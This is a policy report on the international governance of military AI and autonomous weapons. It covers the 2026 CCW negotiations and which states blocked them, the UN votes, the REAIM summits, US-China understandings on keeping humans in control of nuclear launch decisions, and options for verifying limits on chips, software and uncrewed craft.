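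China has few comparable limits. DeepSeek's early model licence prohibited military use "in any way", but the company released R1 in 2025 under a standard open licence with no such restriction. Once a PLA contractor has downloaded a model, DeepSeek cannot switch it off. Chinese law also requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and no Chinese AI company is publicly known to have refused the PLA as Anthropic refused the Pentagon. The drone maker DJI suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in 2022, but both armies kept obtaining its drones through other sellers.

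Russian companies have even less room to refuse, because a law passed in July 2022 bars them from turning down state contracts that supply military operations abroad. Foreign suppliers' terms have also done little to limit military use. Meta's licence for its Llama models bars such use, except by the United States and some of its allies, but Russian developers have adapted Llama for defence work.

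## What has been negotiated, and who blocked what

None of the five governments has accepted a treaty written specifically for autonomous weapons or military AI. They have discussed limits at the CCW in Geneva, in the UN General Assembly, at the REAIM summits, and in direct talks between Washington and Beijing. Russia has resisted new commitments throughout, and since 2025 the United States has moved closer to Russia's position.

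### The CCW before 2026

The CCW, adopted in 1980, is a framework treaty with five protocols, each covering a particular kind of weapon. A protocol binds only the states that ratify it. In 1995, states agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely, and campaigners often cite that protocol as a precedent. The newest protocol, adopted in 2003, deals with clearing explosives left behind by a war.

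The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They decided in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts followed in 2017.

In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles. They agreed that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for their use, and that states should guard against hacking and theft by terrorists. They also agreed not to describe these weapons as if they were human. The principles created no new legal obligations, so all five governments could accept them.

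Attempts to go further failed at the 2021 review conference. In a press release published by UNA-UK, campaigners accused a minority of states, including the United States and Russia, of using the consensus rule to hold the majority "hostage". Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, recorded that the CCW's 2025 annual meeting took 31 minutes and skipped the general debate.

The expert group still made some progress. From 2024 its Dutch chair developed a "rolling text", a list of possible treaty elements that changed from session to session. In September 2025, 42 states called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus. American and Russian opposition had put that outcome in doubt,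 as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*.

### The review conference of November 2026

The review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November had two proposals to consider. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

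Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Diplomats had expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations such as the European Union speak (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*).

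Once the debate started, a clear majority backed negotiating a protocol by 2028. Jurist reported that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives the group's worldwide count as 130. Neither count comes from a vote, and being "open to negotiating" is weak support.

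The draft mandate then weakened in stages. The table is based on Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

| Time | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | The same, but with the main parts in brackets and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
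| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol; in later drafts, an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

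The conference ended just before five in the morning. Russia's head of delegation had reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. If so, the majority's other concessions could not have secured Russia's agreement while that word stayed in the text.

According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while American delegates were looking for a statement everyone could accept. Russia's objections therefore explain the final change of wording better than American ones do. But the United States had also worked to weaken the text, in September and earlier that week, and had proposed taking five years to settle a mandate. Its position also left Russia less isolated, because if Washington had supported a protocol, Russia could still have blocked it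 but would have been the only one of the three largest military powers opposed.

### What the new mandate commits anyone to

The expert group is to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, states will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. That decision also needs consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a protocol again in 2028. Until then, the mandate does not require any government to stop, limit or disclose a weapon.

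A comparison with earlier mandates makes the result look slightly better. The wording for 2021 comes from a document of the United Nations (2022).

| Year | The expert group's task |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

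The group has gone from discussing measures to listing the elements of an instrument, and now has to write one. The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. The General Assembly used the same verb in 2019 when it set up a committee to write a cybercrime convention that Russia had proposed, and the result was a binding treaty. Losing the word "protocol" in Geneva mattered more, because "instrument" can also mean a voluntary code.

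Officials and campaigners disagreed about the value of this outcome. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised the outcome but conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called on states to conclude a legally binding agreement by 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. A drafting exercise is progress after 12 years of discussion, but states could spend the whole exercise arguing over whether the result should be binding.

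### The reasons governments gave

**Russia** repeated its argument that existing law is enough. According to Jurist, it also cited its earlier paper on the need to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. By this reasoning, a new protocol would restrict useful weapons without filling a legal gap. Russia also has a self-interested reason to oppose one, since it is fighting a war in which drones that can attack without a radio link are valuable.

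**The United States** prefers voluntary norms and wants each state to impose its own controls, partly on humanitarian grounds. *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), a US paper for the CCW talks, argues that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and spare civilians, so a ban might lead to more deaths. This is plausible for some weapons, such as a missile that can recognise that it is heading for the wrong ship. The argument is stronger against a broad ban than against rules on testing or on weapons that target people.

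**China** expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one, according to Bot Mutiny. This fits its earlier proposals, because a protocol built on its five conditions would ban hardly any weapon China is likely to want. Beijing also risked little by being open to negotiations that Russia was expected to block.

**Britain** has argued that existing law is enough. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), it did not join the 50 states, including France and Germany, that called for a strict negotiating mandate in October. Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting lists Britain among the countries that wanted a non-binding agreement in November, but also says that European and NATO states supported a protocol or were willing to consider one. These claims are hard to reconcile, but most likely Britain preferred a voluntary text and would not have broken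 a consensus to get it.

**Australia** does not appear in the main press accounts of the November conference. Its earlier position was close to that of its AUKUS partners, and in 2024 all three co-sponsored draft articles on autonomous weapons (listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). The articles combined prohibitions with other measures, all based on existing humanitarian law.

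### The General Assembly votes

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and its resolutions on autonomous weapons have passed easily every year since 2023. These are the votes in favour in the First Committee, which votes on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does.

| Year | Votes in favour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) |
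| 2024 | 161 | Stop Killer Robots |
| 2025 | 156 | Stop Killer Robots (2025) |
| 2026 | 163 | Løvold |

Russia voted against the first three resolutions. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but against the 2025 one, after Trump had returned to office. Britain and Australia supported the 2023 resolution, while China abstained.

The modest 2025 text called on CCW members to finish their list of treaty elements "with a view to future negotiation". A government that could not accept even this seems to have objected to the prospect of a treaty, not only to particular rules. Support in 2026 was almost back to the 2023 level, so the American reversal had little visible effect on other countries.

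These resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly includes more than 60 UN members that are not parties to the CCW. Bot Mutiny reports that their exclusion from the November negotiations led to a rare protest on the last day, when Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair. The Assembly's 2024 resolution had given such states a say by arranging two days of consultations in New York in May 2025.

Russia objects to this route because it regards the CCW as the proper forum. Its position is consistent, but it also keeps the subject in the only forum where Russia can block an agreement alone.

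### The REAIM summits and the Political Declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits to cover all military uses of AI, including the decision-support systems that the CCW talks mostly leave out. The summits' documents are voluntary.

At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including China and all three AUKUS states, endorsed a short "call to action" on responsible use. The Dutch hosts had not invited Russia, which has not endorsed any of the summit documents.

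The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". Sixty-one states endorsed it, including the three AUKUS states but not China. The blueprint called for human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends human control beyond the launch order to the warning data and advice that leaders receive.

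Support had fallen sharply by the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a set of 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. Britain signed, but the United States and China declined. Reuters did not name Australia among the main signatories, though its list was incomplete. Some delegates blamed the reluctance to sign on uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but were afraid to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

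The American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy has a similar history. The Biden administration launched it at the summit in The Hague and issued a revised version in November 2023. States that endorse it undertake to:

- review new systems for compliance with the law;
- have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences;
- train staff to understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias;
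- test systems throughout their working life;
- be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including all three AUKUS members but neither China nor Russia. The first version contained a commitment to human control over nuclear decisions, in nearly the same words as the Seoul blueprint. The United States removed this commitment, the most specific in the declaration, from the revised version. Its removal made the declaration easier to join.

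The Trump administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn from the declaration, but its policy now conflicts with it. In his January memo, Hegseth treats testing and certification as possible "blockers", while states that endorse the declaration promise rigorous testing. A small country that joined because the United States was leading now has less reason to report on its own progress. The declaration may still be useful to Britain and Australia, whose rules already require most of the same measures.

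### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

China and the United States have said more to each other about military AI than they have written down.

| Meeting | In published official accounts | Said by officials, or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 (Biden and Xi) | People should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing further of substance |
| Summit of September 2026 (Trump and Xi) | An American announcement of a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | No detailed rules for using the channel |
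| Shenzhen, November 2026 (Trump and Xi) | China's account: AI should stay "always under human control" | Trump: "joint guardrails" are needed. Bessent: people must always take part in military decisions made with AI |

The Lima understanding is the firmest of the three because both governments published it, but its wording leaves early-warning software almost untouched. A country could use AI to interpret radar data, estimate the size of an attack and recommend a response, and still comply by leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to its president. China accepted this wording two months after declining to endorse the Seoul blueprint, whose nuclear provision also covered the information behind the decision. The blueprint had many other provisions, so the nuclear one may not have been China's reason for staying out.

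The September announcement could matter more in a crisis. In the Philippine Sea example, officials in Canberra had too little time to find out whether jamming, a fault or an attack had silenced their vessel. A channel for AI incidents might help answer such questions if someone responds quickly and has the authority to explain what happened. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reported the announcement, which concerned AI in general. The channel would not automatically include Australia.

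The Shenzhen talks are the hardest to interpret. Trump gave no details of the guardrails, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described a much more specific agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. If the two leaders did agree to this, "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a plan a week in advance.

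Trump and Xi held their talks in the same week as the Geneva conference. American delegates at the conference reported that the two leaders had discussed human control over autonomous weapons, but the United States remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty. These positions are consistent if Washington prefers a private understanding with its main rival to rules written by a hundred other states. A bilateral deal would also be easier to revise as technology changes. But it would not cover Russia, and an understanding that exists only in officials' remarks may not survive a change of president.

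### A treaty inside or outside the CCW

Supporters of a treaty must now decide whether to spend two more years in a forum where Russia has a veto. Løvold thinks serious states will have to look elsewhere. Amnesty International UK made the same case after an earlier failure, citing the treaties on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) as models. Groups of willing states negotiated both outside the CCW, without a consensus rule. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, says governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months.

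Switzerland has argued for keeping the talks in the CCW, describing its expert group as "uniquely placed" because of its membership and more than ten years of accumulated expertise (Switzerland, 2024). The membership is the better argument, because the CCW includes the United States, China and Russia, the states whose weapons most need limits.

The record of the earlier treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions supports both sides. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, and Russia has used both weapons extensively there. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began withdrawing from the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, so even members may leave when the danger grows. But open trade in anti-personnel mines nearly disappeared after 1997, and the United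 States, though it never joined the treaty, largely stopped using them for many years.

Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatise than landmines. Most armies could give up mines without losing a war, but an army under heavy jamming may depend on drones that can finish an attack without an operator. A landmine is also easy to recognise, while the difference between a permitted drone and a prohibited one may be in the software.

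A treaty without the major powers would therefore do little to slow the competition between the United States and China, or between Russia and Ukraine. It could still affect Britain and Australia, which joined both earlier treaties although the United States did not. The cluster munitions treaty lets its members take part in operations with countries outside it. Any AUKUS member that joined a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably need a similar clause, since American payloads may end up in Australian vehicles. Britain is unlikely to join for now because it opposes binding rules.

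States could also use an outside process without leaving the CCW. They could begin drafting a text elsewhere while the expert group works in Geneva, and adopt it if the group has produced nothing binding by the end of 2028. Stop Killer Robots believes that some governments supported the long CCW mandate of 2023 in the hope of keeping the subject out of the General Assembly. If that is right, a credible alternative would put pressure on them. It would also test China's stated openness to a protocol, because Beijing could no longer count on Russia to block the text.

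## Which limits could be checked and kept

The expert group in Geneva is due to draft its instrument by the end of 2028, but governments are unlikely to give up a useful weapon unless they can tell whether their rivals are doing the same. In the stag hunt, a state had to be 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back before it would do so itself, but only about 17 per cent confident if it could count on early warning of the rival's deployment. Radar, cameras and satellites could provide such warning for some limits on military AI, but other limits concern software that outsiders cannot see.

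### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Inspectors can also measure the level of enrichment at a uranium plant. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors have no similar test for an AI data centre, because permitted and prohibited calculations leave no physical traces that distinguish them.

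Unlike a destroyed missile, a targeting model deleted in front of inspectors may survive as a copy, which the state could install on a thousand drones overnight. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from CNAS, the think tank where Scharre works, lists several things about an uncrewed craft that outsiders cannot readily verify, including whether it is flying autonomously or by remote control and in what circumstances it would open fire.

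Governments could let inspectors read the software, but *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) notes that reassuring a rival through transparency can also reveal weaknesses. For example, a Chinese inspector who studied the AUKUS sonobuoy model might learn which submarine sounds it misses.

### What an outsider can observe

| What the limit covers | What outsiders can see | What stays hidden |
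|---|---|---|
| Numbers and types of platforms | Large vessels, aircraft and some weapons they carry | Small drones in storage, and any craft's software |
| Tests and exercises | Date, place and size of large ones | Simulations, and whether people were steering |
| Deployments near a rival | Position and movement of aircraft and surface vessels | Many undersea vehicles, and small drones inside containers |
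| Computing capacity | Large data centres and their power supply | What the chips calculate, and small clusters |
| Command procedures | Published rules | What officers and software do in a crisis |
| Behaviour in use | Courses, distances, collisions, radio warnings and wreckage | Whether a person or a program made the decision |

Limits on how forces behave near a rival are the easiest to check because the rival's crews can record it. Limits on command procedures are the hardest to check, although they matter most for nuclear weapons.

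### Checking chips and code

Most technical research on verification concerns large data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set two tasks: confirming that a state used its declared chips as it said, and confirming that it has no hidden ones. They propose six methods:

- security features inside chips that log what the chips have done;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
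- sensors, such as power meters, that show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

The last three need little new technology, but they may fail if the people who know about a violation are loyal or good at lying. Cheats could probably get around the first three until engineers solve many problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. That would save time but require governments to accept more intrusion.

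These methods are meant for thousands of chips running for months. They might help limit the large models used in planning and cyber operations, but they would miss the V2U, which recognises targets with a single small computing module.

Remote attestation is better suited to drones. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes it as a way to check that a device is running trusted software. In a simple version, the inspector sends the drone a random number. The drone computes a short fingerprint from that number and its software, and the inspector compares this with the fingerprint of an approved version. The random number prevents the drone from replaying an old answer. But the test covers only that moment, so the owner could load different software afterward.

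In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest attaching a tamper-resistant processor to a drone's AI chip. The processor might prove that the drone needs a human in the loop, or even stop it from working without one. They call this "quite speculative". Nobody has shown how to prevent an army from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war begins, or how foreign inspectors could confirm that the processor is installed without learning too much about the drone.

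Random checks during manufacture would catch large frauds more reliably than small ones. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if 1,000 chips have been doctored, testing one chip in every 1,000 produced gives a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. By the same formula, the chance is only about 10 per cent if 100 have been doctored.

Inspecting the model itself is no easier. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, published in 2026, concludes that methods for interpreting neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. It also proposes research to test the hypothesis that limits on computing would reduce military risks.

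### When rivals kept their limits

Scharre and Lamberth studied past attempts at arms control and found that success depends most on a weapon's military value, since states rarely give up something that wins battles. Limits also last longer if the rule is simple, soldiers can obey it in combat, other countries can detect violations, and few countries need to agree. In wartime, fear of retaliation restrains armies more than international disapproval does.

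The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 met most of these conditions. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years, and some had collided. Under the agreement, crews had to keep a safe distance when watching the other side's ships and could not aim weapons at them in mock attacks. The navies also exchanged information about collisions. Both sides had large fleets to lose, and neither gave up any weapons. According to CNAS, collisions and near-collisions became fewer and less serious, but they did not stop. Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ones in 1988.

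Restraint over poison gas held on the European battlefields of the Second World War, although Germany, Britain and the United States all had stocks. "No gas" was a simple rule, masks had reduced the weapon's value, and each side expected the other to retaliate with gas. Japan did use gas in China, which could not retaliate. Neither Japan nor the United States had ratified the 1925 ban on gas, so fear of retaliation probably mattered more than the law in preventing its use.

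Rules for submarines failed in the same war. A 1936 protocol required submarines to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. But submarines were easy to attack on the surface and had no room for survivors. Germany soon abandoned the rules, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. A rule that every armed drone must keep a radio link to its operator would have the same weakness under heavy jamming, because an army that obeyed it would lose the use of its drones.

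Few treaties outside the nuclear field have provided for formal inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, but only two other major ones, covering chemical weapons and conventional forces in Europe. The European treaty has collapsed. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Péczeli (2024) thinks arms control can still manage competition in emerging technologies but cannot stop their development. Most of the five proposals below have the same limited aim of managing competition.

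### Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

China and the United States already agree that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons. The ban might have to cover any autonomous craft that can carry either nuclear or conventional arms, because states could otherwise evade it by calling a craft conventional. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants people to keep sole authority over AI-enabled cyber attacks on the other country's nuclear command systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

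Outsiders cannot observe launch procedures, so only spies or defectors could expose a country that broke a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. Sea and flight tests might reveal a new uncrewed delivery system, but CNAS doubts that other countries could tell whether a particular craft carried a nuclear weapon. The pledge could last anyway, because few leaders want a machine to make the launch decision. Every country would gain from a lower risk of accidental war. Russia would give up the most, since the pledge could ban Status-6, its planned nuclear-armed underwater drone.

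The main objection to the 2024 pledge is that it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, as RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* distinguishes nuclear command, the president's exercise of authority over the weapons, from the wider system that also includes communications. A stronger pledge would have to specify where in that wider system AI must not be used.

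Some countries without nuclear weapons object for a different reason. They fear that a promise of human control makes nuclear use by humans seem legitimate. Su and colleagues report that this concern led the United States to drop the clause from its Political Declaration.

### Rules for encounters between uncrewed craft

CNAS proposes extending existing US-Chinese agreements on air and sea safety to uncrewed craft. Crewed ships could contact these craft on agreed radio frequencies, neither side would blind their navigation sensors or interfere with their control links, and a craft that lost contact with its operator would signal that it had. In the Philippine Sea example, the ban on interference would have kept the Australian operator in control. If the link had failed for another reason, the Chinese operator would have known from the signal why nobody answered the radio warning.

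Civilian shipping rules will not fill the gap soon. A new international code for autonomous ships applies only to cargo vessels and cannot become mandatory before 2032, according to IUMI's *Autonomous unmanned transports* (2026). Older maritime law assumes that a ship has a crew, and Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* asks how an uncrewed vessel could keep a lookout or help people in danger.

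Cheating would be fairly easy to detect because both sides could record courses, distances and radio calls. The rules would benefit all the navies but might benefit the AUKUS states more, since their craft would often operate near China and far from home. Beijing could therefore see the rules as permission for foreign surveillance.

The rules would do little against a government that wanted an incident. In March 2023 a Russian aircraft collided with an American drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. Chinese warships have come dangerously close to American ones despite existing agreements. CNAS proposes letting either side suspend most of the measures at any time. That would make an agreement easier to reach, but one side might suspend the rules during the kind of crisis they were written for.

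### Notice of large autonomous exercises

The Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures for Europe, already calls for 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops. A version for uncrewed systems could require notice of the dates, the area and the number of craft, but no information about their software. Satellites and patrol aircraft would probably detect a large unannounced exercise. They could not show whether software or people were steering the craft, so the threshold should depend on the total number of uncrewed craft, autonomous or not.

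Taiwan and the countries bordering Russia would gain most from advance notice of exercises, because it makes an exercise harder to mistake for an attack. The AUKUS governments already publicise many of their trials, so they would give up less secrecy than China or Russia.

States may also try to evade a threshold. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise, just below the 13,000 that would have obliged them to invite observers. Western governments believed the true total was several times higher. A state could likewise split a swarm exercise into several small ones or do most of its testing in simulators. Even when a state announces an exercise, it may be preparing for an attack.

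### Shared testing standards and incident reports

Militaries could agree on a minimum set of tests of how a system behaves in conditions such as losing its communications link, encountering a decoy or operating in snow. They would then tell each other about serious failures, as the American and Soviet navies did about collisions. This cooperation may start on the civilian side. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the two governments plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models.

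Compliance would be hard to check. A government could compare a reported collision with its own radar records, but it would learn little about failures inside the other country. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification regime.

Reports would also have to arrive in time. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes the planned US-Chinese incident channel as a confidence-building measure because it has no verification or enforcement. The scholar Carla Freeman, cited by AsiaOne, doubts that hotlines to Beijing work. Chinese officials did not answer American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. Freeman says officers wait for the top leadership to agree on a response, which can take days.

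China and Russia might learn the most from shared tests, as their own testing appears weaker. For the Pentagon, this is the strongest objection to sharing them, because better tests would help a rival build more effective weapons. Governments could limit that benefit by sharing tests for dangerous failures, such as firing after losing contact, and keeping accuracy figures secret. A government's own civilians and troops would still be safer if a rival's weapons malfunctioned less often.

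### A ban on autonomous weapons that target people

This proposal, which the ICRC supports, would allow autonomous attacks on missiles, ships and vehicles but not on people, although an attack on a lorry would also kill its driver. Investigators would look for evidence of breaches in footage and wreckage. Ukrainian examiners have already learned a lot from a recovered V2U drone, including that it had no modem. It is harder to prove what a drone was programmed to target. V2Us reportedly run YOLOv5, an image-recognition network whose standard version can identify people, so finding that ability in a drone does not prove that anyone meant to use it.

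A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would benefit civilians and infantry most. It would deny Russia and Ukraine a potentially very useful weapon, since their drones already hunt individual soldiers. Blinding lasers were easier to ban because armies had not come to rely on them. China and the AUKUS states might find a ban more acceptable in the western Pacific, where they would give up little because, as CNAS notes, most targets at sea and in the air are ships and aircraft. But a regional promise would be least likely to hold if a war over Taiwan reached the beaches and cities.

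### Could AUKUS set a standard first?

The AUKUS states could adopt some of these measures without waiting for a treaty. CNAS recommends that the United States first issue a declaration on uncrewed systems, coordinated with Australia, Japan and other Pacific partners, and then negotiate with China. CNAS does not name Britain among those partners, but AUKUS already has a practical reason to write common rules, because its undersea payload project needs shared standards and control systems. The three states could agree on how a craft behaves when it loses contact, which signals it shows, and which tests an updated model must pass. British rules on continuing assurance would be a good model for the tests, though an American administration that treats certification as a possible "blocker" may be less keen on them.

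Whether this would reassure China depends on what the standard restrained. A rule that uncrewed vessels turn away after losing contact would be visible to Chinese crews and would limit what AUKUS craft could do. A shared control system might alarm Beijing because it would also help the three navies hunt submarines together. Su and colleagues list the AUKUS use of AI on sonar data among the potentially destabilising activities that new rules might address.

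Another problem is that Beijing would probably reject a finished standard from the AUKUS states, even a sensible one, because all three are arming against China. Jiang (2026) writes that Beijing blames "the unilateralism of specific countries" for growing security threats, more than the technologies themselves. CNAS adds that China prefers multilateral verification and expects trust to come before inspections. Some Chinese experts also believe the United States misused arms control inspections to gain an opening into Soviet society.

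The Western Pacific Naval Symposium would be a better place to seek wider support. China is a member and hosted the 2024 meeting, and its navies have already produced a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea. The AUKUS states could first follow their own rules and publish the results, then bring a draft that China could change. They could also offer to keep uncrewed submarine hunters out of waters where Chinese missile submarines patrol. China could only partly verify this, because undersea vehicles are hard to find, but a promise about patrol aircraft and surface vessels would be much easier to verify.
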